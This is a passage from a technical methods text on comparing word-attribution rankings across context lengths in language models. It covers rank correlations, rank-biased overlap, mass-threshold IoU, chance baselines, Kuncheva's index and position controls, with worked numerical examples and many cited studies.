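The eight words in the example form 28 pairs. A overtakes F, E, C and B, which makes four discordant pairs, so τ = (24 − 4)/28 = 0.71. Tau is easier to interpret than rho because it converts directly to the probability that two randomly chosen words keep their order, which here is 24/28, or 86%. Tau is often lower than rho for the same data, so we shouldn't compare a tau from one study with a rho from another.

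However, tau also counts every rank equally, so many small agreements or disagreements in the tail of a long list can dominate the result. *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025), which compares rankings of patterns found in graphs, gives this as a reason for not using tau.

One remedy is a top-weighted tau, which gives more weight to pairs that include a high-ranking word. A common version gives each pair the weight 1/r + 1/s, where r and s are the ranks of its two words. Because the ranks differ between the runs, we compute this tau once with the long run's ranks and once with the short run's, then average the two values.

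Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes a different approach. It compares the top word of each list, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, each time measuring what fraction of the words the lists have in common. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024) calls this fraction the agreement at depth d. RBO is the weighted average of the agreements at all depths:

RBO = (1 − p) Σ pᵈ⁻¹ × A(d), with A(d) = (number of words in the top d of both lists) / d

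The sum runs over infinitely many depths, d = 1, 2, 3, and so on. With only n shared words, the agreement is 1 at depth n and stays there, so we can stop the sum at n and add pⁿ for the remaining depths. Leaving out this last term makes the score too low for short lists. With p = 0.9, two identical lists of eight words would score 0.57 instead of 1.

The persistence parameter p, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the weights decline. With p = 0.5, half the weight falls on the first depth, where agreement depends only on whether both rankings have the same top word. With p = 0.9, the first ten ranks account for about 86% of the total weight. Tied words need a separate rule to determine which of them belong in the top d.

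The table compares these measures on two changes to the eight-word ranking. In the first, A rises from last place to fourth, as in the worked example. In the second, H falls from first place to fifth and the other words keep their order. The last column gives the average for random orders.

| Measure | A rises from 8th to 4th | H falls from 1st to 5th | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0 |
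| Kendall's tau | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Top-weighted tau | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

Rho and tau give the same values for both changes, although most people would consider the loss of the top word more serious. The other measures distinguish the two changes, but by very different amounts. RBO also has no fixed value for chance agreement. With p = 0.9 and eight words, an RBO of 0.81 is not far above what random orders produce. With 80 words, the average for random orders falls to 0.12, so RBO values for texts of different lengths aren't directly comparable.

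### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

The choice of measure can determine whether an explanation counts as stable. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) studied LIME, an attribution method that deletes random words from a text thousands of times, records the model's outputs and fits a simple model to them. They first changed only the number of random samples and compared the resulting explanations with those from the default of 5,000. The average similarity was 84% for descriptions of medical symptoms, 82% for tweets and 71.5% for film reviews, which were the longest texts.

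They then used RBO to guide a search for word swaps that would change the explanation without changing the model's prediction. They chose RBO partly because rho and tau treat a swap of the top two words exactly like a swap of the bottom two, and partly because RBO can compare lists containing different words, which is necessary when the text itself changes. The second reason doesn't apply to a context-length test, where both runs rank the same shared words. They set p to 0.75 for film reviews, to put 90% of the weight on the top five words, and to 0.32 for tweets, to put 95% on the top two.

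*The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (Burger, Walter and Le, 2024) compares nine similarity measures. In one example, a patient describes heartburn, and the altered text replaces "lot" with "lots" and "vomit" with "puked". "Heartburn" is the top word in both explanations, but the similarity between them ranges from 0.10 to 0.90, depending on the measure.

They also ran the search for damaging word swaps separately with each measure, counting it as successful when the similarity fell to a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the search succeeded for 98% of the symptom descriptions under the Jaccard index, which is the number of words in both explanations divided by the number in either. Under RBO, it succeeded for 24% with p = 0.5 and 8% with p = 0.9. So the same explanation method, on the same classifier and dataset, looks extremely fragile or fairly robust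 depending on the measure.

The measure that they call Kendall's tau had a success rate of 100%, and they judged it too sensitive to be useful. This is not a reason to avoid the standard tau, which is a different measure. The paper's formula counts the positions at which the two lists contain different words, so a single word that moves up four places creates five mismatches. In the worked example, only three of the eight positions match, which gives a similarity of 0.38, compared with 0.71 for the standard tau. Their "Spearman" is also a different measure, Spearman's footrule, which adds up the absolute differences in rank without squaring them as rho does. It gives a similarity of 0.75 for the worked example.

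A follow-up by Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, gave partial credit when a word's replacement had a similar meaning. At the same 50% threshold, the success rate on symptom descriptions fell from 98% to 8% for the Jaccard index and from 92% to zero for the footrule, but stayed at 24% for RBO with p = 0.5. Most of the apparent instability under the Jaccard index had come from treating words like "vomit" and "puked" as unrelated.

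Shortening the context doesn't change the shared words, so it avoids this problem. We also can't infer much from the success rates of a deliberate search about how much agreement to expect after a cut. But measures differ enough that we should choose one, and its value of p if it has one, before looking at the results. Rho is a reasonable choice for a claim about the whole ranking, though a claim about the most important words also needs a top-weighted measure or a direct count of overlapping words.

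## Overlap of the most important words at different mass thresholds

To check whether the same words matter most in both runs, we have to decide which words count as important. One way is to take the fewest words that together carry a chosen share of the attribution, such as half. Attribution mass is the sum of the non-negative scores over a set of words. The top-mass set for a mass threshold t is the smallest set of words whose mass reaches t percent of the total. Intersection over union (IoU), which is the Jaccard index introduced earlier, divides the number of words in both runs' sets by the number in either:

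IoU(t) = |L ∩ S| / |L ∪ S|

Here L is the top-mass set of the long run and S is that of the short run. IoU is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share no words.

We find each set as follows:

1. Take the rescaled scores of the shared words, which add up to 100 in each run.
2. Sort them from highest to lowest.
3. Add them up one at a time, starting with the highest.
4. Stop as soon as the running total reaches t. The words added so far are the top-mass set.

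In the invented eight-word example, H and D together have 54% of the attribution in the long run (30% + 24%) and 55% in the short run (35% + 20%). At a threshold of 50%, both sets are therefore {H, D} and the IoU is 1. At a threshold of 75%, a fourth word is needed, because H, D and G total only 70% in each run. That word is F in the long run and A in the short run. The sets {H, D, G, F} and {H, D, G, A} share three of their five distinct words, so the IoU is 0.6.

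### From a fixed number of words to a share of the total

Earlier studies usually compared a fixed number k of top-scoring features. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists what makes two explanations of the same prediction disagree. Twenty-one considered the set of top features the most critical information in an explanation, and they typically looked at the top five to ten. All but one of the 25 thought scores from different methods were not directly comparable. Krishna and colleagues therefore defined feature agreement as the fraction of the top k features that two explanations share.

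In one study of sentences from news articles, k was 11, a quarter of the average sentence length, and the feature agreement between plain gradients and gradient × input was 0.61. If two sets of equal size share a fraction a of their words, their IoU is a/(2 − a), so a feature agreement of 0.61 corresponds to an IoU of about 0.44. We need to make this conversion before comparing a top-k overlap from one study with an IoU from another.

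Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) point out in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* that a fixed k may exclude a word that scores almost as high as the last one included, or fill the list with words that hardly matter. Agreement also tends to rise as k approaches the number of words. For example, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features in a dataset on criminal defendants. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three features, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6.

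Kamp and colleagues set k from the scores, selecting every token that scores higher than both of its neighbours and higher than the sentence's average. They tested this rule on a DistilBERT model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. The rule selected 4.5 tokens on average with the attribution method Partition SHAP and 7.3 with integrated gradients, while human annotators highlighted about four. Integrated gradients agreed better with other methods under this rule than under a small fixed k, but no better than under fixed values above five.

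In our example, this rule selects D and H in both runs if we let the last word count as a peak without a right-hand neighbour. Word A almost qualifies in the short run, where its score of 12 is just below the average of 12.5. G never qualifies, despite having about 15% of the attribution, because it is next to H. Leaving G out makes sense for highlighting text, where one word per peak may be enough, but a robustness test should not ignore a word that important.

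A mass threshold avoids this problem and adapts to how concentrated the scores are. In the example, H and D alone reach 50%, but reaching 50% would take four words if all eight had equal scores. However, the two sets may differ in size, which lowers the IoU even when the ranking is the same.

### The curve and the area under it

A single threshold can give a misleading result, so it is better to compute the IoU at many thresholds and plot it against t. Proietti and colleagues use 15 thresholds from 1% to 98%. They mainly use the measure to compare the words that matter for BA with those that matter for NWP in the same contexts. The IoU between the two tasks was about 0.1 to 0.2 at thresholds up to 10% and rose above 0.8 at 98%.

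Part of that rise occurs because larger sets drawn from the same words must overlap more. If each set contains 70 of the same 80 words, they must share at least 60, so the IoU is at least 0.75 even if the scores are unrelated. In general, two sets of m words out of n have an IoU of at least (2m − n)/n. A high IoU at 95% or 98% is therefore weak evidence of agreement, especially when attribution is spread over many words.

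At very low thresholds, a single word may be enough to reach t in both runs. The IoU for that context is then either 0 or 1, and the average over many such contexts is the proportion in which both runs have the same top word. This average is easy to interpret, but it doesn't measure whether the runs agree on the second or third word.

The curve can also dip without a meaningful change in which words matter. In the example, the IoU is 1 at a threshold of 30%, 0.5 at 33% and 1 again at 40%. H has 35% of the attribution in the short run but only 30% in the long run, so at 33% the long run's set also includes D. Someone who tested only that threshold would report poor agreement, even though the top three words are in the same order in both runs.

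The area under the curve summarises the overlap at all thresholds in one number. If we express t as a fraction, the area lies between 0 and 1, and in the example it is 0.87. The calculation has to account for the spacing of the thresholds. Five of the 15 thresholds that Proietti and colleagues use are 10% or lower, so a plain average of the 15 values would give a third of the weight to a tenth of the range.

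The area under the overlap curve doesn't show at which mass thresholds the overlap is low. A curve that starts low and ends high can have the same area as one that starts high and dips later, but only the second supports the claim that the same few words matter most. We should therefore publish the curve along with the area, and choose the thresholds that matter for the claim before looking at the results.

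### Why the long run's extra words must go

So far, the sets have contained only shared words. If we also include the long run's other words, they can enter its top-mass set but not the short run's. The table shows the effect in the example, where the long run has 16 words and the short run has eight.

| t | Short run | Long run, shared words only | IoU | Long run, all words | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
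| 10% | H | H | 1 | P | 0 |
| 25% | H | H | 1 | P, H | 0.5 |
| 50% | H, D | H, D | 1 | P, H, D, Q | 0.5 |
| 75% | H, D, G, A | H, D, G, F | 0.6 | P, H, D, Q, G, R, S | 0.375 |
| 90% | H, D, G, A, F, E | H, D, G, F, E, C | 0.71 | P, H, D, Q, G, R, S, F, E, and C or T | 0.45 |

The area under the curve falls from 0.87 to about 0.40, although the scores are the same. At the 10% threshold, the unrestricted IoU is zero because P, the long run's top word, isn't in the short text.

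The size of the sets limits how high the IoU can be. The intersection can't contain more words than the smaller set, and the union can't contain fewer than the larger one. It follows that

IoU ≤ (size of the smaller set) / (size of the larger set)

The IoU between the full long run and the short run can be low even if the shared words keep the same relative importance. Suppose attribution is spread evenly over all the words in both runs. Reaching 50% takes 320 words in a 640-word context but only 40 in an 80-word context, so the IoU can't exceed 40/320, or 0.125. This limit is the same at every threshold, apart from rounding. If we restrict the long run to the last 80 words and rescale, its scores are identical to those of the short run, and the IoU is 1 at every threshold as long as we break ties the same way.

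Concentrated attribution doesn't have this problem. If the same ten recent words carry 90% of the attribution in both runs, in the same proportions, the unrestricted IoU is 1 at every threshold up to 90%. Comparing two attribution targets by unrestricted IoU therefore penalises the one with more diffuse attribution. Proietti and colleagues found that BA needed more words than NWP to reach a given share of the attribution in the middle and late layers, but fewer in the early layers. They describe restricting rho to the last 80 words when comparing context lengths but mention no restriction for IoU, which matters for interpreting the low IoUs they report for BA.

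If a study doesn't state whether it restricted the sets, readers may be able to tell from the end of the curve. At a threshold of 100%, each set contains every word with a positive score. If all scores are positive, a restricted curve must end at 1, while an unrestricted comparison of 640 words with 80 must end at 0.125. The value at 98% is weaker evidence, because a few words may account for nearly all of the attribution.

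The simplest way to measure how much of the long run's important text we removed is to compute the share of the long run's attribution that falls on the shared words. This share is 50% in the example and 12.5% if attribution is spread evenly over 640 words. Reporting it separately is clearer than letting it lower the IoU.

### Sets that still differ in size

Even restricted sets can differ in size, because scores may be more concentrated in one run than in the other. If we drop A from the example as an edge word and rescale, rho is 1, as we saw earlier. But at a threshold of 75%, the set is H, D, G and F in the long run and only H, D and G in the short run. The IoU is 0.75, the highest possible for sets of three and four words.

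The overlap coefficient removes this penalty by dividing the number of common words by the size of the smaller set:

overlap = |L ∩ S| / min(|L|, |S|)

The overlap coefficient equals 1 whenever one set contains the other, as {H, D, G, F} contains {H, D, G}. If the IoU is low but the overlap coefficient is close to 1, the important words are mostly the same in both runs, but the number of words needed to reach the threshold t differs.

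In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) used both measures to study how language models select genes from a table of statistical results. The models returned lists of different lengths, which could have explained their low IoU with a standard statistical analysis. But the models ranked in the same order by overlap coefficient as by IoU, so Riasat concluded that list length was not the main explanation. In one of the study's tasks, each model gave the same list every time, but the IoU with the correct list was 1 for Gemini 3, 0.14 for GPT-5.2 and 0 for Claude Opus 4.5. An attribution method can likewise select the same words at every context length and still be wrong about what the model uses.

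The overlap coefficient overstates agreement when one set is very large. If the long run's set contains all 80 shared words, the coefficient is 1 whatever the short run selects. It also doesn't fix the problem of unrestricted sets, because a word like P can still push shared words out of the long run's set. At the 75% threshold in the table, the coefficient is 0.75 for the unrestricted comparison.

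Alternatively, we can use the mass threshold only to choose k. We count how many of the top words it takes to reach t in the long run, then take that many top words from each run. With A dropped and a threshold of 75%, k is four and both sets are {H, D, G, F}. This tests whether the same words rank highest, and we can report the difference in concentration separately.

### Near-ties at the cut-off

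A tiny change in scores can also change which words are in a set. Suppose F has 10.1% of the attribution and E has 10.0% in one run, and the other run has the reverse. If each run's set has four words and includes only one of these two, the IoU drops from 1 to 0.6. When two sets of m words differ in a single word, the IoU is (m − 1)/(m + 1), which is 0.90 for sets of 20 words, 0.33 for sets of two and 0 for sets of one. Near-ties therefore lower the IoU most when the sets are small, as they are at low thresholds and when attribution is concentrated.

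When words have exactly the same score, there may be more than one smallest set. At 90% in the table, the unrestricted long run can include either C or T, which are tied. Sorting software often breaks such ties by the order of the words in the text, which can make two runs look more alike than they are. We can instead break ties at random several times and average the results.

Near-ties matter less if we avoid a cut-off altogether. Weighted Jaccard compares the scores directly:

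J = Σ min(lᵢ, sᵢ) / Σ max(lᵢ, sᵢ)

Here lᵢ and sᵢ are word i's rescaled scores in the long and short runs. In the eight-word example, the smaller of each word's two scores add up to 85 and the larger to 115, so J is 0.74. The sum of 85 means that 85% of the attribution falls on the same words in both runs. If the only change is that E and F swap scores of 10.0% and 10.1%, J drops only to 0.998.

Weighted Jaccard also needs to be restricted to shared words. When scores are spread evenly over 640 and 80 words, its unrestricted value is 0.067, lower than the ceiling for IoU. It also changes when the scores become more or less concentrated, even if the order stays the same. After we drop A from the example, J is 0.82 although the rankings are identical. Weighted Jaccard is useful alongside the IoU curve because, if IoU drops sharply while weighted Jaccard changes little, this suggests that words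 with similar scores have swapped places around the cut-off.

### When some scores are negative

The procedure for finding a top-mass set relies on the running total climbing steadily to 100%, which doesn't happen when some scores are negative. In the earlier example of three words that score 6, −5 and 1, the first word alone has 300% of the total, so every threshold up to 100% gives the same one-word set. If the total is negative, even an empty set exceeds half of it, because its sum is zero.

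Proietti and colleagues specify non-negative scores in their formula for the spread of attribution, but they don't specify how to treat negative scores when defining the top-mass set. This matters in practice because integrated gradients and most other methods produce negative scores. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) note in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* that earlier ways of letting k vary, including their own, did not explicitly account for negative scores either.

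Using absolute values makes the sets well defined, but a set with 80% of the mass doesn't then explain 80% of the model's output. Scores of 6, −5 and 1, for example, have an absolute total of 12 but a net effect of only 2. The overlap between sets also doesn't show whether a word's score has changed sign. Krishna and colleagues rank features by absolute value too, but they add a measure called sign agreement, which counts a common feature only if its sign is the same in both explanations. One data scientist they interviewed had seen bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

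For top-mass sets, we can also report the proportion of words in the intersection that keep their sign. If the claim depends on the direction of the effect, it is clearer to build two pairs of sets, one from the positive scores and one from the absolute values of the negative scores, and compute an IoU for each pair.

### Credit that moves to a neighbouring word

When importance shifts from one word to the next, IoU counts a complete mismatch, even if both words belong to the same name. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2023) makes the same criticism of top-k overlap for images, where a shift of one or two pixels can make an explanation look fragile. The paper's alternative counts a top pixel as matched if the other explanation has a top pixel within w pixels in each direction. On pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, the average overlap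 after a deliberate attack was about 40%, but more than 90% with a one-pixel tolerance.

Some of this improvement may be due to chance. For ImageNet photographs with random noise, a tolerance of three pixels raised the agreement of integrated gradients from 0.26 to 0.71. Each top pixel then covers a 7 × 7 square, so 1,000 scattered pixels could cover up to 49,000, or nearly all of a picture at the common size of 224 × 224. Top pixels often cluster, which reduces the area they cover. When Kamath and colleagues also forced them to spread out, agreement rose to 0.84, and the larger covered area may explain part of that increase.

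For text, a tolerance of one word would count "William" in one set as a match for "Walton" in the other if the two words are next to each other. The tolerance has to be small because chance matches increase quickly with it. If each set contains 20 of 80 words and the second set is random, a word in the first set has a 25% chance of an exact match, about a 58% chance of a match within one word, and a 77% chance within two. The chance level for a tolerant score therefore has to be computed with the same tolerance.

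A tolerance of one word can also produce false matches. In the example, at a threshold of 75%, F is in the long run's set but not the short run's. F still counts as matched because its neighbour G is in the short run's set, but G was already in the long run's set too, so it did not replace F. We can prevent this by matching words one to one, so that G in one set can only match G in the other and F remains unmatched.

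Neighbouring words are also less interchangeable than neighbouring pixels. In "not good", it matters a great deal which word is treated as important. The tolerant score is best reported alongside the ordinary IoU, to show how much of the disagreement is between neighbouring words.

### Scoring phrases or sentences instead

We can also compare larger units, such as phrases. In the 2024 paper, Kamp and colleagues describe a 13-token text about shipyard workers. No two attribution methods selected the same top four tokens, and together they selected 12 of the 13 tokens. Yet most methods selected at least one token in each of the verb phrases "are standing" and "are unloading". Across the dataset, the methods agreed more on phrases than on tokens.

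Kamp and colleagues also found that punctuation made up about 10% of the top four tokens for integrated gradients and gradient × input. The texts were pairs of sentences that normally ended in full stops, so punctuation was unlikely to be a clue to the right answer. They suggest that some methods may identify the approximate location of important information but not the exact word. If so, comparing single words would make these methods look less stable than they are.

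However, coarser units make agreement easier. The sentence pairs averaged 24.4 tokens but only 15.3 phrases, and a phrase counted as selected if it contained a top token. Four random tokens would therefore cover a larger share of the phrases than of the tokens.

We can compute top-mass sets over phrases by adding up the scores within each phrase before applying the threshold. Suppose the eight words of the example form four phrases, AB, CD, EF and GH. At 75%, the set contains GH and CD for the long run and GH, CD and AB for the short run, so the IoU rises from 0.6 with words to 0.67 with phrases. At 50%, the IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. GH has exactly 50% of the attribution in the short run, so it reaches the threshold alone, but it has only 46% in the long run, so CD is added to that set. Grouping words into phrases leaves fewer items in each set, so a small difference in scores near the threshold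 can change the IoU a lot.

Studies of language models often score whole sentences. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages the token scores within each sentence. Sums suit a mass threshold better, for the same reason as when we combine tokens into words, although they favour long sentences.

The evidence that sentence scores are more stable than token scores is mixed. *More Than Words* compares explanations of pairs of text classifiers that differ only in their random starting values and mostly make the same predictions. It measures agreement as the IoU of the top 25% of tokens or sentences, and its main results use SHAP, computed by removing whole sentences. The median IoU was higher for sentences than for tokens for all four models on film reviews and medical abstracts. On Wikipedia articles, which had 117 sentences on average, it was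 lower for sentences for all four models, by 4 to 25 percentage points.

The film reviews had only about ten sentences each, so the top quarter was often two or three sentences. For one model, the two classifiers had identical sets of top sentences in 53% of reviews, far more than chance would produce. The paper also reports that a trained and an untrained classifier shared no top sentences in 49% of reviews, compared with 8% for tokens, and treats this as further evidence for sentences. But small sets could produce most of that difference, since two random pairs from ten sentences share none 62% of the time, and two random sets of three share none 29% of the time.

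How sentence scores are calculated also affects their consistency. When the researchers ran SHAP ten times on the same trained model and text, removing whole sentences made the top quarter more consistent in all 12 cases. When they added up token scores instead, the sentences were less consistent than the tokens in eight of the 12. So the improvement came mainly from testing fewer units with a similar number of samples, and adding up existing token scores may not make a comparison between context lengths more stable.

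Sentence scores are also less precise. One film-review classifier changed its prediction after 15% of the text was removed when the most important tokens were removed first, but only after 61% when the most important sentences were removed first. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) reports a similar trade-off for explanations based on interactions between phrases. These agreed better with human annotations than explanations based on single tokens, but performed worse on comprehensiveness, which measures how much the prediction worsens when the highlighted text is removed.

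An 80-word context usually contains only about four or five sentences, which is too few for a useful IoU curve, and we would have to leave out the first sentence if the cut splits it. The same context would contain about 50 phrases at the ratio of tokens to phrases in Kamp and colleagues' data. Words are therefore the best unit for the main comparison, and we can use phrases to check whether the disagreement is mostly between neighbouring words.

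## Baselines that give the numbers a scale

We need two baselines to interpret an IoU. The lower baseline is the agreement that chance and word position produce. Two random sets of 72 words from the same 80-word context, for example, have an IoU of about 0.8. The upper baseline is the agreement between two runs at the same context length. A noisy attribution method may reach only 0.5 when we run it twice on the same text, and a comparison between two context lengths can hardly do better than that.

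### Agreement by chance

Suppose that each run selects k of the n shared words at random. Any word in the long run's set has a probability of k/n of being in the short run's set too, so the sets share k²/n words on average and their union has 2k − k²/n. Dividing one by the other gives

IoU by chance ≈ k / (2n − k)

For n = 80, the approximate overlap expected by chance is 0.053 when k = 8, 0.33 when k = 40 and 0.82 when k = 72, so even random selections overlap heavily at high mass thresholds. The exact average is slightly higher (0.056 when k = 8) because the approximation divides the averages instead of averaging the ratio.

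An IoU above this level may still be luck. The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability that two random sets share exactly x words:

P(x) = C(k, x) × C(n − k, k − x) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. The probability of sharing at least as many words as observed by chance is the sum of P(x) over the observed number and every larger number. In the worked example, at a threshold of 75%, each run's set has four of the eight words, and the sets have three in common. Of the 70 possible sets of four words, 16 share exactly three with the long run's set and one is identical to it. A randomly chosen set therefore shares at least three words 17 times in 70, or 24% of the time, so the IoU of 0.6 is weak evidence of agreement.

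The table shows how much overlap is needed to exceed chance with 80 shared words. The third column gives the smallest number of words in common that random sets reach less than 5% of the time.

| Words in each set | Average IoU by chance | Common words needed | IoU at that overlap | Kuncheva's index at that overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 9 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
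| 40 | 0.33 | 25 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 0.60 | 49 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 72 | 0.82 | 67 | 0.87 | 0.31 |

An IoU of 0.5 is better than chance when each set has 40 words and worse than chance when each has 60. The first and last rows describe equally unlikely results, although their IoUs are 0.23 and 0.87. In the last row, each run selects 72 of the 80 words and leaves out eight. The runs share 67 of their selected words, so three of the eight words each leaves out are the same.

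The number of candidates matters just as much. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models with a hidden trigger, a sequence of three Latin words that makes them switch from English to French or German. It compared the ten attention heads that responded most to the trigger with the ten that mattered most for producing the same language normally, and found IoUs of 0.18 to 0.43. The models have so many heads that two random sets of ten would have an average IoU below 0.01. They would share five heads, for an IoU of 0.33, less than once in a million tries, whereas two random halves of an 80-word context have an IoU of 0.33 on average.

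### Kuncheva's index

The last column of the table corrects the overlap for chance. Kuncheva's index comes from research on feature selection, the choice of which variables to keep in a statistical model. If r is the number of common words,

index = (rn − k²) / (k(n − k))

The index is the actual overlap minus the overlap expected by chance, divided by the largest value that difference can take. It is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones. Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Quantify the Stability of Feature Selection*, argue that a good measure should have a constant value for random selections, whatever the size of the sets. The IoU of random selections changes with set size, so the IoU needed to beat chance varies widely in the table, while the index stays between 0.25 and 0.31.

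*Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) reports the index alongside IoU and gives the index's range as −1 to 1. However, the index can only get close to −1 when each set contains about half the words. For two sets of eight words out of 80, the index is −0.11 when the sets have no words in common.

Kuncheva proposed treating values of the index above 0.5 as high stability, according to *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery* (2021). That rule is too simple for short texts. The index is the ordinary correlation between two lists of ones and zeros that mark which words are in each set, so for random sets it has the same standard deviation as rho, 1/√(n − 1). A value of 0.5, which is the score in the worked example, is therefore only 1.3 standard deviations above chance with eight words, compared with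 more than four with 80 words.

Top-mass sets often differ in size, and Kuncheva's index requires equal sizes. Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020), in *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*, give a version for sets of a and b words:

(r − ab/n) / (√(ab) − ab/n)

This equals Kuncheva's index when a = b, and it reaches 1 only if the sets are identical. After we drop A from the worked example, the sets at 75% contain four and three of the seven remaining words and share three, so the score is 0.73.

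Unequal set sizes narrow the range between the IoU expected by chance and the highest IoU possible. For sets of 8 and 40 words out of 80, chance gives 0.09 and the maximum is 0.2. The same problem arises in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (Shomali, Victor and colleagues, 2026), which compares the parameters that language models use for mathematics in four languages. In many layers, Hindi overlapped less with English than with German or French. This may be because non-English languages share some mechanisms, or simply because English had the largest set of parameters, which enlarges the union. The overlaps were well above a random baseline except in the first and last few layers, but being above chance doesn't make two IoUs comparable when the sets differ in size.

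If a measure has no convenient formula for the score expected by chance, we can estimate that score by drawing many pairs of random sets of the same sizes, scoring each pair and averaging the results. Bommert and Rahnenführer do this for measures that give credit for similar features. Such measures can also be useful for text. For example, if a name occurs twice and the attribution moves from one mention to the other, we could count the two mentions as a match, as long as we score the random sets by the same rule.

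### Agreement that comes from position

All these calculations treat every word as equally likely to be selected. Lasnier and colleagues defend this assumption for attention heads by citing evidence of near-uniform specialisation among them, but it is wrong for words in a text, because models tend to favour recent ones. If each run's top eight words were drawn at random from the last 12, the formula with n = 12 would give an IoU of 0.5, compared with a chance level of 0.05 for 80 words. That overlap would look impressive, but it would show only that both runs favour recent words.

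One control is to compare the long run of one passage with the short run of another. We match words by their distance from the end, so the last word of one passage is paired with the last word of the other, and then compute rho and IoU. Since the words are unrelated, agreement above chance must come mainly from position. The control needs no extra model runs, because with 100 passages we can pair each long run with the 99 existing short runs from other passages. The paired passages should come from different documents, or at least from distant parts of the same one.

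Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) used a similar control in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*. They sampled many answers to the same question from Qwen3-4B and measured how much each of thousands of internal features, computed on the question, contributed to each answer token. They compared pairs of tokens by the IoU of their top 100 features. Nearby tokens in the same answer overlapped more than tokens from different answers, but this difference disappeared once the tokens were about ten apart. Any overlap at longer distances therefore reflected what all the answers had in common, such as the question, which a purely random baseline would not have shown.

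The other control is to compute rho after removing the effect of position. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied why reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, tend to write much more when the working starts with "Okay" than with "First". At each later position, they measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed when they swapped the first token, and how much attention the model gave that token. The average Spearman correlation between the two was 0.32 to 0.40, depending on the model, the dataset and the first token. Because both quantities could vary with position, they also removed the linear trend from each. The correlations were still 0.25 to 0.38, so a linear trend in position explained only a small part of the relationship.

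For attribution scores, the simplest adjustment is a partial rank correlation:

ρ adjusted = (ρ_LS − ρ_LP × ρ_SP) / √((1 − ρ_LP²)(1 − ρ_SP²))

L and S are the words' ranks in the long and short runs, and P is their rank by position, counting back from the last word. In the worked example, rho between the two runs is 0.76, and their correlations with position are 0.86 and 0.57. Adjusting for position lowers rho to 0.64, so position accounts for some of the agreement but not most of it.

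This formula, like a straight-line fit, assumes that importance rises or falls steadily with position, so neither suits a run where importance peaks at both the start and the end of the context. In that case, we can replace position with the average rank of words at the same distance from the end in other passages, calculated separately for each run.

An adjusted rho can also be too strict. Recent words may rank high because the model depends on them, and the adjustment removes that agreement too. The adjusted rho measures only the agreement between runs that we couldn't have predicted from position alone. To test a claim that recent words matter most, we should compare the two runs' unadjusted average profiles directly.

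### The upper limit

If two long runs of the same passage have a rho of only 0.6, a rho of 0.55 between the long and short runs means that shortening the context changed very little. Agreement between repeat runs is therefore the practical upper limit for the comparison. For a method that uses random noise, such as SmoothGrad, we measure this agreement by repeating the run with a new random seed. With more than two repeats, we can average over every pair (ten pairs for five repeats), which is the usual approach in the feature-selection research that Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell review.

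We should repeat the short run too, because it may be more or less noisy than the long one. If r_L is the rho between two long runs and r_S the rho between two short runs, the highest rho we can expect between the two lengths is approximately

√(r_L × r_S)

For example, if r_L is 0.64 and r_S is 0.49, the limit is 0.56. An observed rho of 0.44 would then be 79% of the limit, which is much better agreement than 0.44 alone suggests. The formula is exact for ordinary correlations with independent noise but only approximate for rank correlations. IoU has no equally simple formula, so it is best to report the IoU between repeats next to the IoU between lengths.

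A low limit is a reason to reduce the noise before drawing conclusions. Averaging the scores of m repeats raises the expected agreement from r to about mr/(1 + (m − 1)r). If single runs correlate with each other at a rho of 0.5, averages of five runs should correlate with each other at about 0.83.

Integrated gradients gives the same scores every time, apart from tiny numerical differences, so its repeat-run agreement is close to 1. This doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because a deterministic method repeats its errors too. A more informative test changes a setting that shouldn't matter, for example by using 50 steps instead of 20. If the target depends on a trained component, we can also refit that component on a different part of the data.

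Proietti and colleagues found that integrated gradients appears to have missed a pattern in Mamba-1.4B, a model that uses no attention. The method showed no clear peak in attribution at the start of the context, while gradient × input and SmoothGrad both showed one. Proietti and colleagues concluded that the peak exists but is unstable under a single estimate with integrated gradients. Because the method is deterministic, repeating that estimate would have produced the same result.

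Agreement between different attribution methods at one context length is another reference point. One method can agree with itself across lengths better than it agrees with another method, so this baseline is not an upper limit. If integrated gradients and gradient × input have a rho of 0.5 on the full context, while integrated gradients has a rho of 0.7 between the long and short runs, then changing the method alters the word rankings more than shortening the context does. A claim about individual words is then more vulnerable to the choice of method than to the choice of length.

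### Reading rho and IoU together

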